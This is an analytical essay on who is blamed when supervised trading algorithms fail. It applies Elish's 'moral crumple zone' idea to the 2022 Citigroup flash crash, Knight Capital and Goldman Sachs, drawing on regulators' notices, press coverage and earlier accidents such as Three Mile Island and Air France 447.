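# Who takes the blame when a supervised trading algorithm fails

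## Trading supervisors and the moral crumple zone

Algorithmic trading means buying and selling shares, futures and other financial instruments with software that sets some part of each order, such as its size, price or timing. Software now places most orders on large exchanges, but firms still put a person nominally in charge, usually a trader and sometimes a technician or manager. When the software fails and prices swing suddenly, or a firm loses a fortune in minutes, that person is the easiest to find.

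Whether that person could have done anything about the failure is a separate question. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term compares this person to the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human takes the damage and the machine's reputation is protected.

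It is far from clear that Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone carries over to trading. She took her cases from a nuclear plant, an airliner and self-driving cars. A supervising trader, who watches a running trading algorithm, is nominally in charge of it and may stop it, seems to be in about the same position as the operators in those cases. But regulators can also fine the bank, and the trader does not absorb that share of the blame.

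### The path of an order

Suppose a trader at an investment firm has to sell 200,000 shares for a pension fund before the market closes. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the trader enters the share, the quantity and the lowest acceptable price, and picks an execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time. EU law treats this as algorithmic trading even though a person chose the share, the quantity and the price limit. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading meets the definition in MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order. Software that only routes an order to a trading venue falls outside the definition.

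The trader has more control at the order screen than at any later point, because every figure is there to read and correct. A slip there can also do the most damage. For example, the trader might type an extra zero and ask to sell 2,000,000 shares instead of 200,000.

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches the market. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry trade association FIA, describes the usual ones. A maximum order size, or "fat-finger" limit, catches orders that are too large, such as one with an extra zero typed by mistake. A price tolerance catches orders priced too far from the current market. A maximum intraday position limits how large a position a trader, a group of traders or the whole firm can build up during the day.

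A hard block is a pre-trade control that the trader cannot override, so it would stop the order for 2,000,000 shares if the order failed the check. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override to let the order proceed. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

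The difference affects who takes the blame. With a hard block, the decision belongs to whoever set the limit, and FIA advises that staff independent of trading manage position limits whenever possible. A soft block leaves the decision to the trader and gives the firm evidence that a named person received a warning and carried on. The strength of that evidence depends on the warning. One clear message about the quantity is hard to miss, but it is less clear what a Citigroup trader could have learned from 711 alerts in 2022.

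Once the order is through, the execution algorithm takes over. It might cut the intended 200,000 shares into 400 orders of 500 and release them through the afternoon. The trader watches how many shares have sold, at what prices, and how many remain. Most such software lets the trader slow the selling, change the price limit or cancel the remainder. But the algorithm, which the trader did not write, chooses the individual orders.

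Slicing also makes a mistaken order harder for the controls to catch. If the order for 2,000,000 shares passes the first check, the algorithm sends it out as 4,000 orders of 500 shares, each small enough to satisfy a limit on the size of a single order. Firms therefore also need cumulative checks, which add up the slices. *Mind the gaps*, a commentary on ESMA's guidance by the consultancy Deloitte, includes these checks in its list of what firms have to show.

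The firm in this example reaches the exchange through a broker, which applies its own limits before the exchange applies another set. FIA warns exchanges against setting size limits too tightly, so an exchange's limit is likely to catch only gross errors. The exchange can also interrupt trading if prices swing violently, but nobody at the investment firm has a say in that.

The remaining option is to stop the algorithm. A kill function cancels all of an algorithm's open orders at once. FIA calls this a kill switch, and its version typically blocks new orders too. FIA encourages firms to build one into their own trading software, precise enough to shut down a single system, and says that both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate it. A broker may also have one, and the trader should not be able to reverse the broker's decision to use it.

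A kill function has limits that affect what anyone can fairly expect of the person who controls it. FIA describes its use as a last resort that rests on a "qualitative decision", so someone has to judge, under pressure, that stopping is better than carrying on. The function can cancel only orders that are still waiting and cannot reverse completed trades. If the firm's connection to its broker fails, the trader may not be able to cancel even the waiting orders, and the firm would typically have to ask the broker to cancel them by hand.

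By this stage the trader, the programmers, the staff who set the limits, the broker and the exchange have all contributed to one sale, but only the trader was at the screen when it happened.

### Control spreads, responsibility stays

Elish's argument concerns this mismatch. Automation divides control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly" and stays with the nearest operator. Her plainest example is a rule of American aviation law, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft. Software now controls the aircraft for far more of a flight than the pilot does, but courts still treat the pilot as ultimately liable.

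Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the core, so operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for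 human failures". Elish notes that this phrase leaves out the layout of the control room, a manager's decision to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and valve tests that cut corners to save money.

The second is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. On an Airbus A330, a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, and in normal operation it blocks any command that would make the aircraft stall, or lose lift. When ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the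 nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing with his stick. The whole sequence took a little over four minutes. French investigators listed the system's design and the crew's training among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

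Elish writes that the operators' actions "without a doubt" led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse, but she objects to explaining the accident by their actions alone.

She also describes a case in which the operator did not become a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A technician who typed an incorrect series of commands very quickly could trigger a fault in which the machine released radiation while displaying an error that meant it had released none, so the technician would try again. A technician who had pressed the wrong keys seems easy to blame, but the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a headline with the phrase "Computer Mistake".

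Elish uses this contrast to identify when she expects moral crumple zones to form. They tend to form immediately after a highly publicized accident. The Therac-25 overdoses, however, became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. The operator's position also matters. Therac-25 technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who said they felt pain, whereas the crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 could see that something was wrong. Finally, the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, while the reactor and the airliner, on her reading, performed as designed during a mechanical failure.

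These conditions suggest a tentative prediction for trading. A sudden fall in prices is public within seconds, so the press will be looking for a culprit long before any investigator reports. If a defect in the code makes an algorithm send orders nobody intended, the case resembles the Therac-25, and the blame should fall on the firm. The trader risks being blamed when the algorithm correctly carries out a mistaken instruction, which is closer to the Airbus case.

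Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the structure of the system helps determine who will be blamed before anybody goes looking for a culprit. She gives the example of certification, under which an autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. A soft block works the same way. It has done its job once the warning is on the screen, so a trader's decision to override it will look like human error however poor the warning was.

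The main limit on the argument, as Elish states, is that she studies cultural perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and not theories of legal liability. Her evidence for those perceptions is also thin, since she cites a selection of headlines and news stories without a count of the coverage as a whole.

The Flight 447 case has since shown how much that limit matters. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, calling them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reported. The companies had blamed pilot error, but the presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". Each company received the maximum fine, €225,000, which DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009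 crash* (2026) described as symbolic. The conviction is not final. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) confirmed that the company would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases.

In one of Elish's two main cases, newspapers blamed the crew, but seventeen years after the crash a court blamed the companies. This does not refute Elish, who wrote about the newspaper coverage, but it shows that headlines do not reliably predict the legal outcome. The verdict is also an imperfect test because the pilots had died, so the court never had to choose between convicting them and convicting their employer.

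### Responsibility gaps and liability sinks

Elish's moral crumple zone is easy to confuse with a responsibility gap, where nobody can properly answer for what an automated system did. The reasoning behind the gap is that the designers could not foresee the system's behaviour, the user did not control it, and a machine cannot be guilty of anything. In a moral crumple zone, somebody does answer, but it is the wrong person or at least too few people.

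*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) offers a good reply to the claim that such gaps are unavoidable. A doctor may not know how an AI system will perform with a particular patient, but others can still judge whether relying on it was reasonable given what the doctor knew. Similarly, a trader cannot foresee each slice that an execution algorithm will send, but others can judge the decision to use that algorithm for that order at that time. Elish thinks responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone fit together. She starts from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of how computing erodes accountability, for instance by involving so many people that no one seems to be in charge, and argues that operators absorb the responsibility when such gaps open.

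A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal liability when a system fails. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, took the term from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They worry that a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation from software will become a liability sink, mostly for practical reasons. A patient who sues the software company has to find and prove a defect in an opaque product, which is slow and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital often pays in the end through vicarious liability, the rule that an employer answers for its employees' wrongs, but only after the doctor is found at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit hurts a clinician professionally and personally, whoever pays.

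*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses "liability sink" for a person who bears the legal burden and "moral crumple zone" for one who bears the moral burden. The same person can be both, as with the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one to carry criminal liability. Prosecutors brought no charge against Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues also say that the driver had certainly been negligent, so a person can deserve blame even when it is badly shared out.

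There is reason to expect fewer liability sinks in trading than in medicine, because a financial regulator can fine a bank for its own weak controls without finding any trader at fault. A personal accountability rule, which makes a named individual answerable for an activity of the firm, is a reason to expect more of them, though that individual may well be a senior manager and not the trader at the screen.

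### The control test

"Limited control" is the weakest part of Elish's definition because everyone's control is limited by something. If any limit counted, every operator ever blamed for a failure would be a moral crumple zone, so the definition needs a threshold. Under the control test, a blamed person's control was limited if they lacked the information, time or authority to prevent or stop the failure.

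The test draws on Elish's comparison of her own cases. The Therac-25 technicians lacked information. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that the plant was in trouble but, in her words, lacked "sufficient information or authority" to correct it. Philosophers set similar conditions for fair blame. Porter and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could practically have chosen not to cause it and could reasonably have foreseen it. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI targeting systems, requires that they be aware of the situation, able to intervene and free to decide. She adds that ignorance is no excuse for people who kept themselves uninformed, and this also applies to a trader who never looked at the screen.

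Time should count as a separate condition, because a person may have everything else needed to intervene. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions the Autopilot software gave up control less than one second before impact. The driver could see the road and had the authority to steer, but didn't have enough time to avoid the crash. Trading algorithms can send many orders in the time a supervisor takes to read a warning.

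Being able to prevent a failure is different from being able to stop it once it starts. The trader who typed an extra zero could have prevented the error, because the figure was on the screen, nothing forced a hurried entry, and the trader had the right to change it. Whether the same trader could have stopped the selling ten seconds later depends on the display, the kill function and the speed of the algorithm. If the failure came from a defect hidden in the code, the trader could not have prevented it but may have had several minutes to notice strange orders and cancel them.

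Flight 447 is a difficult case for the control test. Elish writes that the pilots "should have had enough knowledge and time" to recover from the stall, so on a literal reading they pass the test, which would make them a poor example of her concept. But the stall warning was of little use, because it fell silent when the danger was greatest and returned when a pilot did the right thing. "Information" is better read as what a competent person in that seat could have made sense of in the time available. On that reading, the pilots had much less control than the instruments on the flight deck would suggest. The same reading is appropriate for a trader facing hundreds of alerts. It also makes the test harder to apply, because it requires a judgement about competence and training, and the answer will often be a matter of degree.

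The same control test is a useful check on human oversight, a legal or organizational duty to have a person monitor an automated system and be able to intervene. A firm can satisfy this duty on paper by giving someone a screen and a stop button. The test is meant to establish whether that person can use them in time.

### Four forms of blame

The question "Who got the blame?" rarely has a single answer, because several parties can assign blame. The press, politicians and anyone else with an audience can blame someone publicly. An employer may discipline someone with a suspension, a lost bonus or a dismissal. A regulator or exchange that sanctions someone usually imposes a fine or a ban. Courts can impose liability through criminal convictions or civil damages.

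These four are worth separating because they can fall on different people, as the blame from newspapers and from judges did over Flight 447, and because they arrive at very different speeds. Elish suspects that they are connected, arguing that public perceptions of fault can influence formal decisions through media accounts and official accident reports. If she is right, a trader whom the press has singled out should tend to fare worse later with the employer, the regulator and the judge. The Paris judgment points the other way, but it is only one judgment and is under appeal.

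Evidence that blame matches control, or that it falls on the firm, would count against applying Elish's idea to trading. If a trader types the wrong quantity, has time to read a clear warning, overrides it and then loses their job, that is ordinary responsibility, and the algorithm adds nothing to the explanation. If a regulator fines a bank for having no hard block and takes no action against the trader, then the bank, which owns the technology, has taken the blame that a moral crumple zone would shift to the trader.

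In real cases, the bank may well receive a public fine while the trader is quietly dismissed. That would support Elish on one form of blame and count against her on another. Discipline by the employer is the hardest of the four forms to check, because firms seldom announce what they did to a trader, whereas regulators and courts publish many of their decisions. The absence of any report of a dismissal is therefore weak evidence that nobody lost a job.

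## Citigroup, 2022: one trader, 711 alerts and a fine on the bank

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion of them. Automatic checks stopped more than half of the order. An execution algorithm began selling the rest, and share prices across Europe dropped within minutes. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount.

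Two British regulators later investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of large banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the order's progress almost minute by minute. Both resulted from settlements with the trader's employer, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, and were meant to establish what the firm had done wrong. Neither regulator had to decide how careless the trader had been, so the notices are better evidence about the bank's systems than about the trader's conduct.

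### From $58 million to $444 billion

That morning a client asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares. To offset part of the risk, the trader planned to sell a basket of European shares, starting with $58 million worth.

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients products that closely follow the price of a share or an index. Traders there could use a spreadsheet tool to work out which shares a basket needed, but it was unavailable, so the trader went straight to the desk's order screen and picked a ready-made European index. The trader could set the basket's size in either the "Notional" field, for its value in dollars, or the "Quantity" field, for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was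 worth about $7,684, so the system created $444 billion of orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

An early American Banker report, *Citigroup’s fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million*, cited unnamed sources and said the trader had made a different mistake, adding an extra zero. That would have turned $58 million into $580 million. The real order was more than 7,000 times too large, which can happen when someone types the right number in the wrong place.

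The trader checked the size before going on, but looked at a field that was wrong. The field, "Value at Benchmark", normally shows the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. Because the price feed was down, the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, which may not look odd on a sale, this was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

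The false reading resembles the full tank that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. But those operators had no direct indicator to check, while the Citigroup trader's screen showed the correct information.

### The alert window

At 08:56 a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" opened with 711 alerts in a single list. Only the first 18 lines were visible. The rest could be read by scrolling, 18 at a time, but the system did not require this. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling.

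The PRA counted 65 hard blocks and 646 soft blocks among the 711 alerts. The hard blocks applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader could not override them, and they stopped 58 of the 349 orders. Some orders probably broke both limits, which would explain why there were more hard blocks than stopped orders. Most of the soft blocks concerned individual orders worth more than $50 million, or orders for more than 30% of the shares usually traded in a day.

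Another soft block, set at $100 million, covered the total value of a basket. Its alert should have been the most useful one, but it was at the very bottom of the list. The system could not calculate the total without price data, so the alert read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the desk's term for the value of a whole basket). Even a trader who read all 711 lines would not have found the total there.

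The bank had reason to know that traders might click through this window. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate. That November another trader on the Delta One desk closed the same kind of window during a smaller incident, and explained that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss a warning that often appears for harmless reasons, but Citigroup left the window's design unchanged.

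After the override, a second box appeared, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It listed 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

### What the checks stopped and what they let through

The FCA traced the basket through the bank's systems as follows.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the order screen stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
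| Went on to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| That system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Later checks suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Stayed available for trading until the cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The table also shows why the two regulators' figures differ. The PRA writes that orders worth $196 billion entered the bank's algorithmic trading system, while the FCA, announcing its fine, put the amount sent to the algorithm at $189 billion. The FCA's figure excludes seven orders that the system refused because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The FCA instead counts them in the $255 billion it gives for the amount blocked, while the $248 billion in the table leaves them out.

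None of these checks both covered the whole basket and could stop it. The $444 billion was spread over 349 stocks, so the average order was about $1.3 billion, well below the $2 billion limit. The erroneous basket was already divided into hundreds of orders before it reached the execution algorithm.

Since May 2013, Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had traded under a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. The bank never extended the block to its London desk. The FCA concluded that the incident "would not have occurred" with such a block.

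A second hard block would also have been enough. For orders that went directly to an exchange, the system rejected anything above 95% of a stock's average daily volume. Orders bound for the execution algorithms faced only a soft block, at 30% of average daily volume, so traders who used an algorithm had less protection against a gross error than those who did not.

By 13 May, eleven days after the crash, Citigroup had put a $4 billion hard block on the London desk's baskets and a limit on average daily volume for orders going to the algorithms. It also cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. The bank closed these gaps so quickly that the nine-year delay is hard to defend on technical grounds.

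### Fourteen minutes in the market

The execution algorithm started at 08:56:40. It was a common type that spreads an order over the day to match the usual pattern of trading, and it performed as the bank expected. The failure began with a mistaken instruction, unlike Knight Capital's in 2012, which began in software.

Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The regulators say only that the erroneous orders "coincided" with the fall. Other traders' algorithms probably made it worse, and trading was light because of the holiday.

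Other checks inside Citigroup's trading system suspended orders as they ran. One paused trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. At 15% it suspended only eight orders. The FCA believes the old threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

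The bank also had a team to monitor orders from its own traders, but that team was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. The regular team was short of staff, with one position vacant for a year. Within six seconds of the algorithm starting, 284 alerts appeared on the cover team's monitoring system, one for each order above $25 million. The display linked all of them to a single desk and trader. Nobody on the cover team escalated them. The team was answering clients' questions about the falling market and looking for the cause by calling other trading desks and searching the newswires.

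A separate team watched for signs of disorderly trading across the bank. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that the order generated, so the team saw only eight. It emailed the cover team at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the order ended. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to discover the error, partly by luck. At 09:07 they opened the desk's risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected to see a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing rapidly and concentrated in Europe. The trader went back to the order screen, saw what had happened and, "after several attempts", cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had begun to fill 283 of the 284 orders, and Citigroup lost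 $48 million.

### The control test at three points

The control test gives different answers for entering the order, overriding the alerts and cancelling.

The trader made an ordinary but avoidable slip when entering the order. They had most of what they needed to get it right. The two fields had different labels, the correct total was elsewhere on the screen, and the trader could change the entry or start again. The notices mention no deadline, although a trader with an unhedged position has a reason to be quick. The one check the trader made failed because of the false reading of −58,000,000. But someone about to send orders in 349 stocks, using a manual method because the usual tool was down, could reasonably be expected to look at a second field.

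The trader's blame for the override is less clear. The trader had the authority to cancel everything, and nothing in the notices suggests that the window would close or proceed by itself. But the trader lacked usable information. Neither regulator reports which alerts filled the 18 visible lines, so we cannot know how alarming the window looked to someone who did not scroll. If Delta One traders often saw a similar window for trivial reasons, a quick override was bad practice but predictable.

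However, a correct basket of $58 million in 349 stocks would have averaged about $166,000 per order, far below the soft limit of $50 million, and should have set off few size warnings, if any. A window full of them was a sign that something was wrong, even if the trader could not tell what. Choosing "Cancel all" would have meant a few minutes of retyping.

The trader's acceptance of the confirmation box is much harder to excuse. The box showed a single total, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount and was visible without scrolling. It seems to fit the description of a clear warning that a named person saw and accepted. The FCA mentions the box but directs its criticism of the design at the 711-line window, and the PRA doesn't mention the box. The notices don't describe how prominent the total was, and a trader who has just dismissed one window may dismiss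 the next by habit. Even so, on the published facts the trader had enough control at this point to prevent the sale but did not use it.

The trader was only partly to blame for not stopping the sale sooner. The algorithm ran for nearly 14 minutes, and the trader had full authority to cancel the order, but for the first ten minutes did not know that there was anything to stop. The order screen let traders follow an order's progress, and a 4% fall in the market might have prompted the trader to check it. But the trader believed that a $58 million order was being sold gradually over the whole day, which would hardly need constant attention. The bank had assigned constant monitoring to other people, who had 284 alerts in front of them before the first minute was up.

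Once the trader knew of the problem, cancelling took several attempts and more than three minutes. The notices do not explain why the earlier attempts failed. A trader who needs several attempts to stop an algorithm during a market crash has less control than their formal role suggests. Between 08:57 and 09:10, the firm had better information than the trader but made poorer use of it.

The trader could have kept the mistake from reaching the market but had only limited control over how much damage it did afterwards, so Elish's term applies at most to the blame for the damage. A newspaper can reasonably blame the trader for typing a number in the wrong field and confirming it, but blaming the trader alone for a $1.4 billion sale leaves out the missing hard block and the two monitoring teams.

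The PRA calls the trader's input mistake the "immediate cause", and without it none of the bank's weaknesses would have mattered. But no trader can avoid typing errors forever, and a bank that processes orders every day can be sure that somebody will eventually make one. The hard block that Citigroup lacked is meant to stop this kind of error. The bank had nine years to install it, while the trader had roughly two minutes between entering the order and its release.

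### Headlines about a typo

Citigroup was the first to blame the trader publicly, announcing on the evening of 2 May 2022 that "one of our traders made an error when inputting a transaction". Banking Dive treated the statement as a lesson in the dangers of manual input. Mellor (2022) appeared the next morning under the headline *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*. The blame reached the trader quickly by the standards of Elish's account, before anyone outside the bank could have known about the alert window or the New York hard block.

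The coverage varied, however. Treasury & Risk (2022) reported the trader's mistake but called the crash a setback to the bank's long effort to improve its controls. BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* quoted John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, who said the problem was "not the mistake per se" and pointed to the algorithms it had triggered.

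Press coverage could also link the wrong person to the crash. About a week later, *Citi looks for new manager in Delta One unit* (Cruise, 2022), a Reuters story, reported a vacancy in the bank's Delta One business. An earlier headline on the story announced an overhaul of the team linked to the crash. Reuters corrected it and clarified that the manager whose departure created the vacancy had no part in the error and had left for unrelated reasons.

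The regulators had published their findings by May 2024, giving reporters good reason to blame the bank, but the coverage shifted only part of the blame away from the trader. Sloan (2024) called the episode "one of the costliest typos ever" but also reported the regulators' concern about weak controls. The TRADE's headline, *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, attributed the fine to the trader's error. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) also mentioned the trader in its headline but attributed the damage to poorly designed systems and ineffective monitoring. Bloomberg Law's *The 15 Minutes on the Citi Trading Desk Behind Flash Crash* (2024) was more sympathetic to the trader and opened with a description of a trader working from home without the usual tool.

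These few articles fit Elish's expectation that early blame falls on the operator. They have the same weakness as her own selection of news coverage, since there are only a handful and headline writers favour a simple story about a person. Unlike the operators in her cases, the trader stayed anonymous. Neither notice gives a name, and reporters wrote about "a London staffer" or "one Citigroup trader". Anonymity presumably reduces the harm to the trader's career and private life, although colleagues and future employers may well know who it was.

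Citigroup kept to its original explanation even after paying. When the Swiss stock exchange's regulator fined the bank, The Standard's *Citi fined by Swiss exchange regulator over 2022 fat finger flash crash* quoted a company statement that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". Citigroup attributed the error to an individual without crediting the trader for identifying and correcting it, which is close to what Elish means by protecting the reputation of the technology at the expense of its operator.

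### Fines on the firm

The regulators held the bank responsible. The FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all. Both fines include a 30% discount because the bank settled early. Because of the settlement, no court or tribunal tested the findings.

The FCA found that Citigroup had broken three rules. Two are general principles that require a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organize its affairs responsibly with adequate risk management. The third requires firms that trade by algorithm to have suitable limits and to prevent erroneous orders. The PRA relied on similar duties and a duty to test and monitor trading systems properly. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

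The FCA calculated its fine from the revenue that the relevant London desks had earned since May 2013, when New York received its hard block on baskets. That starting date shows that the FCA faulted Citigroup for the years in which London had no such block. The PRA considered the bank's wider record. It had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018, and it cited earlier incidents, including a software fault in May 2021 that generated more than a million orders in a single stock before staff stopped it manually.

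Regulators in other countries also held the firm responsible. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt-based European business €12,975,000 for lacking effective systems and risk controls. Zawya reported that Citigroup again referred to an "individual error" in response. Citigroup was also fined 500,000 francs in Switzerland.

None of these decisions penalised the trader or a manager, and neither British notice mentions a separate case against either. The published record contains no criminal charge or lawsuit against the trader. This is good evidence against calling the trader a liability sink, but weaker evidence that the regulators thought the trader blameless. The rules they enforced are duties on firms, so a trader could not have breached them. Applying the British rules for named individuals would have required a separate investigation, which a regulator may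 open and close without announcing it.

The managers' absence from the record matters as much as the trader's. Someone either chose to give New York the hard block but not London or failed to notice the gap, and someone left the price threshold at 15% for two years. The notices attribute these choices to "the Firm" or to a desk. If the trader escaped formal blame because the fine went to the company, so did everyone who had years to prevent the incident.

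### The trader's job

Citigroup's treatment of the trader is the least certain part of the case. In June 2022 American Banker reported, again from unnamed sources, that the bank had placed the trader on leave while it reviewed the incident. By then the bank had concluded that human error caused the trade and had ruled out working from home as a cause. According to the same report, it was also investigating why its own systems let the orders through, so it wasn't treating the trader as the only explanation.

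Leave during a review is a normal precaution and not necessarily a punishment. Caproasia's *Citigroup Fat-Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings But Approved the Orders* (2024) states that the trader "had since left" the bank but gives no source, date or reason. The published evidence does not show whether the trader was dismissed, resigned under pressure or took another job.

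## Knight Capital and Goldman Sachs: failures that began in software

The software at Knight Capital, a large stockbroker in New Jersey, sent orders that no trader or customer wanted, whereas Citigroup's carried out a trader's mistaken instruction. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's systems bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On 20 August 2013, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent thousands of mispriced orders to the American options exchanges.

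The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American securities regulator, fined both firms but penalized none of their employees. The comparison with the Therac-25 would predict this, since the software failed to do what its designers intended. But Goldman reportedly put four technology specialists on leave within a week, so the comparison may predict how regulators assign blame but not how employers do.

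### Old code on the eighth server

The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) settled the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings. The order traces the failure to SMARS, a program that received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges.

In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in SMARS, but left the code on its servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the customer's parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

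In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate the new function instead. This was safe only if all eight SMARS servers received the new code. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the servers.

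Knight had about an hour and a half to catch the mistake before the market opened on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, so its name should have looked odd to anyone who knew the code. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they came in. Unlike the Citigroup trader, who had to click to get past the 711 alerts, Knight staff could ignore the emails without taking any action.

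### Forty-five minutes of unwanted orders

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In all, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

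Senior staff could see that something was wrong when the market opened, because large positions were building up in an account where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to an order. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not tell from its size where the trades had come from. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that would stop orders. The main risk screen gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. In heavy trading, the screen also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

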